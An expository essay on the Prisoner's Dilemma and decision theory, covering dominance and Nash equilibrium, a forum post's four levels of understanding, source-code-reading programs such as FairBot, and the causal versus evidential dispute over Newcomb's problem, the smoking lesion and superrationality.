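# Four levels of understanding decision theory, and why readable source code matters for cooperation

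## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the case for defecting

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Philosophers took it up because it challenges the idea of rational choice. Each player follows an argument for defecting that looks sound, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

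Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that gave it its name, to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells it roughly as follows. Police have arrested two accomplices in a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

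The same dilemma can arise without crime or punishment. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Each is better off keeping it whatever the other does, but both would be happier if they swapped than if both kept their caps.

### The payoffs

In the table below, one player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's.

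| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row most prefers to defect while Column cooperates, which gives her a payoff of 5. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 0 if she cooperates while Column defects. Column ranks the outcomes the same way from his side. Other numbers would work too, as long as they keep this order.

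The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player values an outcome with everything taken into account. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the 5 for exploiting a cooperator already includes the effects of Row's conscience, her reputation and her concern for Column. People new to the game often object that they would cooperate because they would feel bad about betraying someone. If so, the table does not describe their situation. If remorse lowered the value of exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2, Row would prefer mutual cooperation to every other outcome and would have no reason to defect against a cooperator. Game theorists call the resulting game a stag hunt, and it is a much easier problem. Unselfish players can also face exactly the table above, for example when each wants to raise money for a different charity.

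### The dominance argument

Row does not know what Column will do. If he cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. She should defect in both cases, so she does not need to know which one she is in. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation because it gives her a higher payoff against every choice the other player could make.

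Column can go through the same steps. Both defect, and each collects 2 when each could have had 3.

The argument for defecting requires a player to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on the game. Row doesn't need to know what Column wants or believe that he is rational. Assuring her that Column is decent and will probably cooperate therefore doesn't weaken the argument, because if he does cooperate, she gets 5 by defecting.

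Row can choose only a row of the table, not the cell in which both players cooperate. So the fact that two players who ignored the dominance argument would both end up richer does not show that the argument is wrong. Someone who wants to defend cooperation has to explain how Row's own choice bears on which column she ends up in, which the dominance argument as it stands does not allow.

### Nash equilibrium

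A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium point as a combination in which each player's strategy gives that player the highest payoff "if the strategies of the others are held fixed".

Mutual defection is the only cell of the table that passes this test. A player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can raise theirs from 0 to 2 by defecting too.

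Nash also let players randomise, for instance by cooperating on the toss of a coin, but this adds no further equilibrium. Whenever Row cooperates, she would have earned 2 more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so she can always improve a mixed strategy by removing cooperation from it. Nash noted in passing that, in general, no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy. One of his short worked examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, −1 each for mutual defection and, when only one player defects, 10 for the defector and −10 for the cooperator. He listed mutual defection as its solution without comment.

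An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a poor outcome. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the usual technical objection to mutual defection, which is that mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates it. This means that at least one player does better and neither does worse, and here both do better. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game for this reason. They thought it counted against treating a game's Nash equilibria as its natural solutions. In this game, though, dominance is enough to make the case for defecting, without any general faith in equilibrium.

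### Expected utility and decision theories

Often a player has some idea of what the other will do, and wants to use it. The standard tool is expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, a player takes each way the world might be, multiplies the utility of the resulting outcome by the probability of the world being that way, and adds up the results. Say Row thinks Column is as likely to cooperate as to defect:

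- cooperating has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5;
- defecting has an expected utility of ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5.

The result doesn't depend on the choice of one half. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, her expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2 from defecting. Defecting is better by exactly 2 for every value of q. But both calculations use the same q, so they assume that Row's estimate of Column is the same whether she cooperates or defects.

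The dominance argument used only the order of the numbers, but sums like these involve averages, which make sense only if the gaps between the numbers mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way of giving the gaps a meaning, which is to measure preferences with lotteries. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. If Row's worst outcome is set at 0 and her best at 5, then valuing mutual cooperation at 3 means that she is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a three-fifths chance of her best outcome and a two-fifths chance of her worst. Mutual defection, at 2, matches a gamble with those chances reversed.

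A decision theory is a rule for evaluating acts. Given a player's options, beliefs and desires, it ranks the options and recommends the top one, but it doesn't prescribe what the player should want. The orthodox rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The main rival theories all keep some version of this rule but differ in which probabilities they use to calculate expected utility. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities should depend on an act only through what the act causes, not through what it is merely evidence for.

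A decision procedure, by contrast, is the actual process, in a mind or a program, that turns a player's information into an action. Consider two computer programs that play this game. One estimates the chance that its opponent will cooperate, calculates the expected utility of each action and chooses the action with the higher value. The other consists of a single instruction to defect. Both always defect, which is the correct choice under the orthodox theory, but only the first uses a procedure that resembles the theory. A person can also accept a decision theory, explain it well and defend it in print, and still act out of habit or fear.

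The difference is easy to miss because of how the mathematics is phrased. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. Two of the conditions are that the person can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). "Can be represented as" means that the theorem describes a pattern in what the person prefers and leaves open what goes on inside them when they choose. That process hardly matters to a player who sees only the other's final move, but it matters a good deal to one who can look at it beforehand.

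### What the argument takes for granted

The dominance argument holds Column's choice fixed while Row varies hers, so it compares Row's payoffs only within a column, 5 with 3 and 2 with 0. It never compares the 3 for mutual cooperation with the 2 for mutual defection, because those outcomes differ in Column's choice as well as Row's.

Reasoning of this form can go badly wrong when that assumption fails. Someone who enjoys smoking might wonder whether to quit. She considers two cases, one in which she dies young and one in which she lives to be old, and observes that in either case she would have had a better time smoking. By Row's reasoning, she should keep smoking. This is a mistake because smoking changes how likely each case is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory uses this example to show that the sure-thing principle, a close relative of dominance reasoning,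 is reasonable only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise requires independent states in any adequate decision table.

Row seems to be in a better position than the smoker, because she sits in a separate cell and can't influence Column's choice. If independence means the absence of causal influence, their choices are independent. But suppose Column thinks very much as she does. Her decision is then good evidence about his, even though it has no effect on him, and the two outcomes in which they act differently look improbable. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational player should take this into account.

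The argument also assumes that neither player can make their choice depend on how the other decides. Nash built this assumption into his theory, in which each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Communication alone would not help Row and Column much. They could promise to cooperate, but if nobody enforced the promise, the payoffs would stay the same and each would still gain by breaking it.

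Letting one player see the other's move first does not help either. David Hume described the problem two centuries before Flood and Dresher, with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each could use the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second knows that once his neighbour's crop is in, the neighbour has no reason to return the favour, so he offers no help, and both lose their harvests. The payoffs in the table lead to the same result. If Row moves first and cooperates, Column gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, and if she defects, he gets 2 by defecting instead of 0. Row can see that he will defect in either case, so she defects.

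In this version, Column responds to Row's act, and Row cannot see how he will respond. Suppose instead that each could inspect the other's decision process before acting. Column could then adopt the rule of cooperating if Row's process leads her to cooperate with him, and defecting otherwise. Row would read that rule and find that defecting now gets her 2 instead of 5, because a process that leads her to defect also leads him to defect. The numbers in the table are unchanged, but she can no longer reach the cell with the 5 in it. Two such rules could wait on each other forever unless they are stated carefully. Duclaux and colleagues describe the setting in which theorists have worked this out. Each player submits a program that reads the other's source code, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium between programs even though it is not one between acts.

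Repeated play is a more familiar remedy. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defection in later rounds, so cooperating now can benefit a player later, but how a player should reason about a single round stays the same. Flood and Dresher's own experiment used repeated play, with two colleagues playing one hundred times in a row. Nash told them that departures from constant defection over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting would be irrational in a game played once. The game that matters here is played only once, so this remedy is unavailable.

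Two assumptions about the single choice remain. A player may know the payoffs, see why mutual defection is the equilibrium, and master a theory of how to escape it, yet still lack a decision procedure that acts on the theory or that the other player can check. What should a player infer about the other's choice from their own way of deciding? What changes when the other player can inspect that way of deciding before moving?

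## Four levels, from knowing the payoffs to acting on a theory

*Four levels of understanding decision theory*, a June 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes four levels, from knowing the payoffs to acting on a theory. At level 1, a player understands the payoffs. At level 2, she sees that mutual defection is the equilibrium and wants to avoid it. At level 3, she knows formal theories of when and how players can avoid it. At level 4, she runs such a theory in a form the other player can check.

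The levels are stages in understanding and using decision theory, not rival theories. A player studies causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theory at level 3, and she could master all four without getting any further. The main example is the family of logical decision theories, which includes the functional and updateless kinds. Roughly, a player who follows one of these theories chooses as if her decision settles the result wherever the same reasoning takes place, including in another player's head. Someone can understand exactly why two followers of such a theory would cooperate, and want to follow it too, but still not make her own choices that way.

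In a later comment, the author explained the post with a fictional classroom. The students have learned all about game theory and decision theory and really want to cooperate, and the post was meant to explain why they might still fail to when they play a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In the same comment, the author criticized the post for assuming a lot of background, perhaps offering little new to readers who had it, and never making clear what mistake any real person was making. The author added that the point might be obvious even to the students. In the post, the author calls the taxonomy "kind of a fake framework" that might help clear up some misconceptions and doesn't offer it as a finding about how minds develop, so the four levels are best taken as a way of sorting examples.

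### Seeing the problem

A level 1 player can read the payoff table, which in the post has the same numbers as the one above. She can also tell that she would prefer mutual cooperation if the only other possible outcome were mutual defection. But she hasn't yet thought about what Column wants, so she may not notice that the 5 is hard to get, because it requires him to cooperate while she defects. A player stuck at this level expects to get 5 and is surprised when she gets 2.

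Some players don't reach level 1. They dislike the bad things that happen to them, but they keep undoing their own earlier efforts or choose for reasons that make no sense given what they say they want.

At level 2, Row also looks at the payoffs from Column's side. Column wants his own 5, which would leave her with 0. She understands why mutual defection is the only stable outcome, but she would much prefer a different one. She also suspects that the game's symmetry matters. If Column were an exact copy of her in an identical cell, she would feel fairly confident about cooperating, since the copy would presumably do the same.

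But she can't explain what makes the copy special, so she doesn't know which other cases the idea covers. If Column is her brother, who had the same upbringing and tends to think as she does, she can't tell whether he is similar enough. A player at level 2 has a hunch in favour of cooperating and a precise argument for defecting, and she will probably follow the argument.

### Having a theory and running one

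A level 3 player can replace the hunch with mathematics. She knows what reasoning players need to reach mutual cooperation reliably, and when she could get away with exploiting the other player. The author's test is whether she understands the behaviour of a few simple programs that play the game after reading each other's code. FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot, a stricter variant, cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and the level 3 player can explain precisely why. She also sees the attraction of choosing in advance the way of deciding that does best across all the situations she might face, instead of judging each act when the time comes.

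She can't do this herself. In its general form, the calculation may take too long for any real computer, or no algorithm may be able to complete it in every case. For example, a professor who has published on logical decision theories might face a stranger in a single round of the game. She can prove theorems about what two ideal reasoners would do, but neither she nor the stranger can tell whether the other is anything like an ideal reasoner.

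At level 4, a player's actual decision comes from a fairly simple algorithm, perhaps source code, and her opponent can inspect it. She may be free to rewrite it, provided her opponent can confirm that the version shown is the one that will run. If she could show one program and run another, reading the first would be worthless. She cooperates with FairBot and PrudentBot and defects against CooperateBot, and her opponent can verify this beforehand.

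In the author's account, even this player runs the theory only in some circumstances and against some opponents. If she plays the professor, whose intentions she cannot check, each will probably get 2.

For this reason the outcome depends on both players' levels. The author argues that if one player is at level 1 or below, the other will cooperate or defect for reasons that have little to do with decision theory. The second player might cooperate because he feels friendly and trusts the first to do the same, and otherwise he will defect. Decision theory begins to matter once both players reach level 2, but until both reach level 4, the result probably depends on other things as well.

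Reaching level 4 does not require a logical decision theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay mostly about conflict between advanced AI systems, points out that a causal decision theorist can reach it. If her only options are to cooperate or defect, she will defect. But if she can commit herself to a readable rule, such as cooperating when the other player's code is identical to hers and defecting otherwise, the rule affects the other player by ordinary causation, because he reads it. Level 4 is distinguished by a working procedure that the other player can check, and followers of several theories could have one.

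### What level 4 requires besides understanding

According to the LessWrong post, a player needs three things in addition to knowing the theory. She has to model the other player correctly, which can take hard thinking. Her own mind has to be clear enough for the other player to model. And there must be a reliable link between what she says beforehand and what she then does.

Modelling matters because a theory that recommends cooperating with some opponents and defecting against others is useless to someone who can't tell them apart.

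Row's being readable matters too, because Column has the same problem with her. A separate problem is that Row may describe her intentions sincerely and then fail to carry them out. Suppose Row can read Column reliably, so she defects whenever he is going to defect. When he is going to cooperate, she promises to cooperate and keeps her word with probability r. Under the standard payoffs, Column then expects 3r from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so he does better by cooperating only if r is above two thirds.

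How hard this is depends on what kind of player she is and how capable the other player is. It may be fairly easy for players with easily accessible source code. The author thinks it is very hard for two humans, because neither can inspect the other's decision process and because level 4 also requires some control over one's own patterns of thought. Two people alone in a room, with no computers and nobody to enforce an agreement, can't necessarily use decision theory to cooperate robustly, even if both understand it. They might well cooperate anyway and sincerely credit their shared understanding of the theory, but the author suspects that in many such cases the real cause is friendliness or a sense of honour. The author cites no experiment for this and argues instead from how little people can show each other of their own minds.

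According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two players who consult the same decision theory as an ideal may still have different decision procedures. They may set up the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts where the ideal calculation is too long. Two of the students could endorse the same chapter of the textbook, but one might think mainly about how alike they are while the other remembers being bluffed at cards last week. Their choices would then be much less correlated than you would expect from their essays.

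People's faces reveal something about how they make decisions. Nate Soares, one of the originators of functional decision theory, has argued that we constantly leak such information and that others act on it. An untrustworthy person is more likely both to defect and to look untrustworthy, so defecting seems to be correlated with being distrusted.

The same essay on rationalist confusions contains a reply, which philosophers call the tickle defence. Row already knows roughly how trustworthy she is and what she is thinking about her own expression. Once she takes that into account, her final choice may tell her nothing more about how she looked to Column. Seriously considering betrayal may itself produce the telltale flicker, whether or not she goes through with it. If so, her face can give Column a rough idea of her character without giving him the knowledge of her final choice that level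 4 requires.

### Whether the levels form a ladder

One reader of the post liked the separation between modelling a theory, comparing theories and acting on one, but objected to numbering them as a single sequence. The reader thought that level 1 looked necessary for level 4, but that levels 2 and 3 seemed to depend on each other. The reader also found it unclear why a player would need to understand any formal theory to avoid mutual defection.

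The author agreed with the last point, that humans often cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas without understanding decision theory. The levels concern only avoiding mutual defection robustly and for decision-theoretic reasons. The author still defended the order of the levels. Level 2 doesn't require level 3, because someone can see the equilibrium and want to escape it without knowing how.

Simple programs are harder to place on the four levels. FairBot doesn't understand decision theory, so it would fail the test for level 3, yet under the right conditions it may carry out a decision process correctly. The author allowed for this in the post by saying only that level 3 is probably a prerequisite for level 4 "among humans". In the discussion, the author added that the people who wrote the program can have the understanding instead. The researchers then understand the theory, the program does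 the modelling, and the test set-up lets each program see the other's real code. On this account, all three are still necessary, but no single player needs to have them all.

That saves the four-level scheme, but the levels now describe a player together with her designers and surroundings. It also doesn't address the first reader's earlier point that evolution or a lucky search might produce a program that avoids mutual defection without anybody understanding why it works. Such a program could do everything a level 4 player does, and the author's definition would exclude it only because of where it came from.

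### Friendliness and honour

Human beings may be an example. Another reader thought it unfair to set friendliness and honour aside as unrelated motives, since evolution might have selected them as rough ways of doing what a decision theory would recommend. The reader added that people's brains are messy, and that people don't need to understand their own decision theory to act on it.

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an essay on how natural selection shapes decisions, gives one account of how this could happen. It uses a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he will already be safe and will gain nothing by paying. If the driver is a good judge, the hitchhikers who reach town are the ones who were going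 to pay.

In the essay, natural selection has the driver's role. Parents with too little built-in desire to care for their children leave few descendants, so the minds that exist today come from parents who did care, even if they might otherwise have favoured themselves. A sense of honour could have spread similarly, if neighbours could recognise people who kept their word and gave them more help.

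A more conventional explanation is that evolution may have left our decision theory unchanged but given us a strong dislike of breaking promises, body language that shows it, and some skill at reading it in others. The hitchhiker then pays because breaking his word would feel worse than losing the money.

If honour is a preference, the payoffs already include it, and an honourable player is probably in a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. If honour is part of how she decides, the payoffs don't need to change, and she is escaping a real Prisoner's Dilemma by a method she couldn't explain.

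Two honourable people would cooperate with each other under either version, so watching them play an opponent who always cooperates would be more revealing. The level 4 player defects against CooperateBot, because she gets 5 instead of 3 and can't change its behaviour. Most friendly people would probably feel bad about doing that to a trusting partner. If they refuse, either the 5 is worth less to them than the table shows, or their sense of honour is only a rough substitute for the theory.

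## Causal and evidential decision theory against a near-copy

A level 2 player suspects that she should cooperate with an exact copy of herself, but she can't say why, or whether her brother is similar enough to her for the same to apply. An evidential decision theorist can tell her exactly how similar he would have to be, while a causal decision theorist will tell her not to cooperate with any copy, however close. Philosophers have argued about this since around 1970, mostly by discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

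### The two formulas

The two theories put different probabilities into Row's expected utility. In evidential decision theory (EDT), she uses the probability of each state of the world conditional on her act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S is a possible state (Column cooperates or Column defects), u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds, and Σ means adding up the results for both states. P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. Roughly, it is how likely Row would consider S if she learned she had done A, so V measures how welcome the news of her own act would be. Richard Jeffrey set out this theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) without using the idea of causation.

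Causal decision theory (CDT) changes the probability and keeps everything else:

U(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × u(A, S)

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses it to compare the two theories. To work out P(S | do(A)), Row starts from her beliefs about what causes what, sets her act to A, updates whatever the act would cause, and leaves the rest alone. Under EDT, her act is evidence about whatever led her to it, such as her upbringing, and so about anyone who had the same upbringing. Setting the act with do(A) removes this evidence by cutting the act off from its causes. Nothing Row does affects Column in his separate cell, so P(Column cooperates | do(A)) is her overall probability that he cooperates.

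Earlier causal theorists wrote the formula with conditionals. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that S would hold if Row were to do A. Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). Lewis's 1981 version lists the ways the things Row cares about might depend on her acts, and weights each by its unconditional probability. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the founders of CDT were asking what would happen if the agent chose differently, and shows that their formulas agree whenever that question has a definite answer.

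### How close a copy has to be

Let p be the probability that Column's choice matches Row's, whichever choice she makes. Under the standard payoffs, the evidential calculation is:

- cooperating is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p;
- defecting is worth 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p.

Cooperating is better when 6p > 5, or p > 5/6 (about 83%). If Row thinks her brother is 90% likely to match her, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 2.3, so she cooperates. At 80%, the values are 2.4 and 2.6, so she defects.

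A causal theorist defects at every value of p. If q is Row's overall probability that Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 3q + 2, as before. Learning that Column is her exact copy may change q, but defecting is still worth 2 more than cooperating.

An evidential theorist playing as Row cooperates only if the average of two probabilities exceeds 5/6: the probability that Column cooperates if she does, and the probability that he defects if she does. So p should not be read as the proportion of the time that two players happen to agree. Suppose Row and Column come from a town where 95% of people cooperate, each for their own reasons. Their choices will match about 90% of the time, which is above the threshold. But Row's choice is no evidence about Column's, so she should think him 95% likely to cooperate whatever she does. The two probabilities are therefore 95%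 and 5%, which average one half, and an evidential theorist defects.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

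| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that money measures utility and the predictor is right with probability p. For an evidential theorist, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One box is better when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. A causal theorist takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells find that, on the causal calculation, taking both is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking one, however confident the theorist is that the million is there.

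Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem is the same problem as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether she gets her own million.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions, and Lewis turned its third into the third condition of the prisoners' dilemma by removing details that make no difference. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the choice. An excellent process of this kind would be to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and see what it does. The replica can be imperfect, and the most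 readily available one is another person facing the same choice, such as the prisoner in the next cell.

Lewis's threshold for average reliability is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The standard payoffs have the same structure, since all four cells of the table follow from each player either keeping 2 or giving the other player 3. So r is 2/3 and the threshold is 5/6. The brother has to be much more reliable than Newcomb's predictor only because 2 is larger relative to 3 than the thousand is relative to the million.

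In Lewis's version, the theories already conflict when the chance of being matched is 51%, so all four outcomes are still possible. This answers some philosophers' objection that a player who is nearly certain of being matched has ruled out two of the four cells and no longer faces a real Prisoner's Dilemma. If Lewis is right that the dilemma is equivalent to Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes one box should cooperate with a close enough copy, and anyone who takes both should defect. Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect. He also thought the equivalence answered people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too strange to learn from, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

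### Riches and dominance

The best-known argument for EDT asks causal theorists why they aren't rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, who rejects it, puts it roughly like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT end up richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem, and CDT does not.

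Nobody disputes the first premise. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Likewise, two evidential players who are near-copies usually collect 3 each, while two causal players collect 2. V measures average return, so a premise that the rational act is the one with the highest average return would assume EDT. Wells therefore presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation.

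Causal theorists usually argue from dominance, and Spencer and Wells set out the standard version before criticising it:

1. If one option is better than another in every state that the agent knows she can't affect, choosing the worse one is irrational.
2. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, and she can't affect which it is.
3. So she should take both boxes.

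The clause about what she can't affect rules out the earlier smoker's reasoning, because smoking changed how long she was likely to live. Row's choice doesn't affect Column.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, suggests asking what a better-informed friend would want you to do in such choices. A friend who could see Column's choice would want Row to defect in either case. Gallow thinks the pull towards cooperating comes from confusing control over what one believes with control over the world. As Row leans towards cooperating, she becomes more confident that Column will cooperate, and this can feel like causing Column to cooperate. The evidential theorist can answer that Row has to use her own evidence, not her friend's. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but sympathetically describe the thought behind it, which is that to work out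 how well an act will turn out, you should consider only the possible worlds in which you do it.

One-boxers tend to end up richer than two-boxers. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Wells makes the same point with a version in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer. But a blue-eyed person who knows her own eye colour gives up $1,000 by taking only one box.

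The comparison with eye colour is the weak point in this reply, because people can choose to take one box but can't choose their eye colour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the predictor responds only to the act the predictor expects, and that it is fair to reward people for a predicted act but not for how they decide. A causal theorist will answer that by the time anyone chooses, the prediction is as settled as eye colour. She can agree that it would have been rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT notes, and still insist that taking one box is irrational at the time of choosing.

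Lewis regretfully concluded that the argument over riches was a standoff. He had hoped to show that a predictor could make any kind of rationality unprofitable, including the evidential kind. But a predictor who convincingly announces a large enough reward for some choice makes that choice evidentially rational, so she can't openly reward people for being irrational by EDT's standards. Evidential theorists can therefore consistently deny that rational people should ever expect to end up poor in this way.

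### The smoking lesion

The standard case against EDT takes place in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of other people get. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000.

A causal theorist smokes, since abstaining can't remove a lesion. An evidential theorist apparently abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Having it raises her chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, which lowers her expected payoff by 980,000. If smoking makes her even about a tenth of a percentage point more confident that she has the lesion, the bad news outweighs the pleasure. Most people find it absurd to abstain for this reason. Yet, as in Newcomb's problem, a process she can't influence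 settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Anyone who wants to smoke here and take one box in Newcomb's problem has to find a relevant difference between a lesion and a predictor.

Ellery Eells defended EDT with the tickle defence, discussed earlier. Here the tickle is the craving that the lesion causes. Once the agent has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion: P(lesion | craving and smoking) = P(lesion | craving). Statisticians say that the craving screens off the act from the lesion. If it does, an agent who follows EDT can smoke.

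The defence answers the objection, but it does so by making EDT's recommendations match CDT's, which removes EDT's case for cooperation. If Newcomb's predictor works from beliefs and desires that the agent also knows about, those beliefs and desires screen off her choice from the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Eells accepted this. By the same reasoning, Row would defect against her near-copy.

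It is doubtful that the defence works in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections. Some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, and someone who does may still not know how they combine to produce her choice. The theories can also recommend different acts when the predictor knows more than the agent about how she decides. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* adds a complication for twins. Self-knowledge screens off Row's choice as evidence about what Column does, but her act can differ from her choice if she slips. If twins are prone to the same slips, her act could still be evidence about Column's.

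### Superrationality and the right kind of likeness

Another argument for cooperation relies on the symmetry of the game. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that because the players' positions are identical, the same choice must be rational for both. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed a similar idea in *Scientific American* in 1983 and named it superrationality. A superrational player assumes that the other players are superrational too, infers that they will all make the same choice, and picks the choice that is best if everyone makes it.

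Hofstadter also tried a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on twenty of his friends. Each friend made a single choice, which he matched against the choices of the other nineteen. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

The symmetry argument leads to cooperation only if Row assumes that rational players choose alike and also treats her own choice as settling which of the two matching outcomes she is in. Someone who accepts the dominance argument also thinks rational players choose alike, but concludes that they both defect. Reasoning from both premises is EDT with p set to 1. Superrationality adds a reason to set p so high, which is that the players share a standard of rationality. The choices of Hofstadter's friends suggest that this is risky to assume about real people.

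Row and Column also need to be alike, but only in how they make this kind of decision. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that argues along superrational lines, points out that a replica with different hair or different tastes in food would do just as well. The players needn't be good at making such decisions, since, as Lewis noted, two players might be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality.

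The tickle defence adds that Row's likeness to her brother helps the evidential argument only if it extends to something she can't yet predict, such as how her current reasoning will end. If they are alike because the same aunt brought them both up to be suspicious, and Row knows this about herself, she may learn nothing new about him from her final choice. So two strangers working through the same unfamiliar argument could be better replicas for this purpose than two people who have known each other all their lives.

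Philosophers disagree about how to decide even when two agents are certain to act alike. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, which isn't true causation but is just as good for making sure that things get done. Lewis thought that each prisoner should defect even if both were certain to decide alike.

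### Where the dispute stands

In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Recent work has mostly looked for cases that count against one theory without assuming how many boxes one should take.

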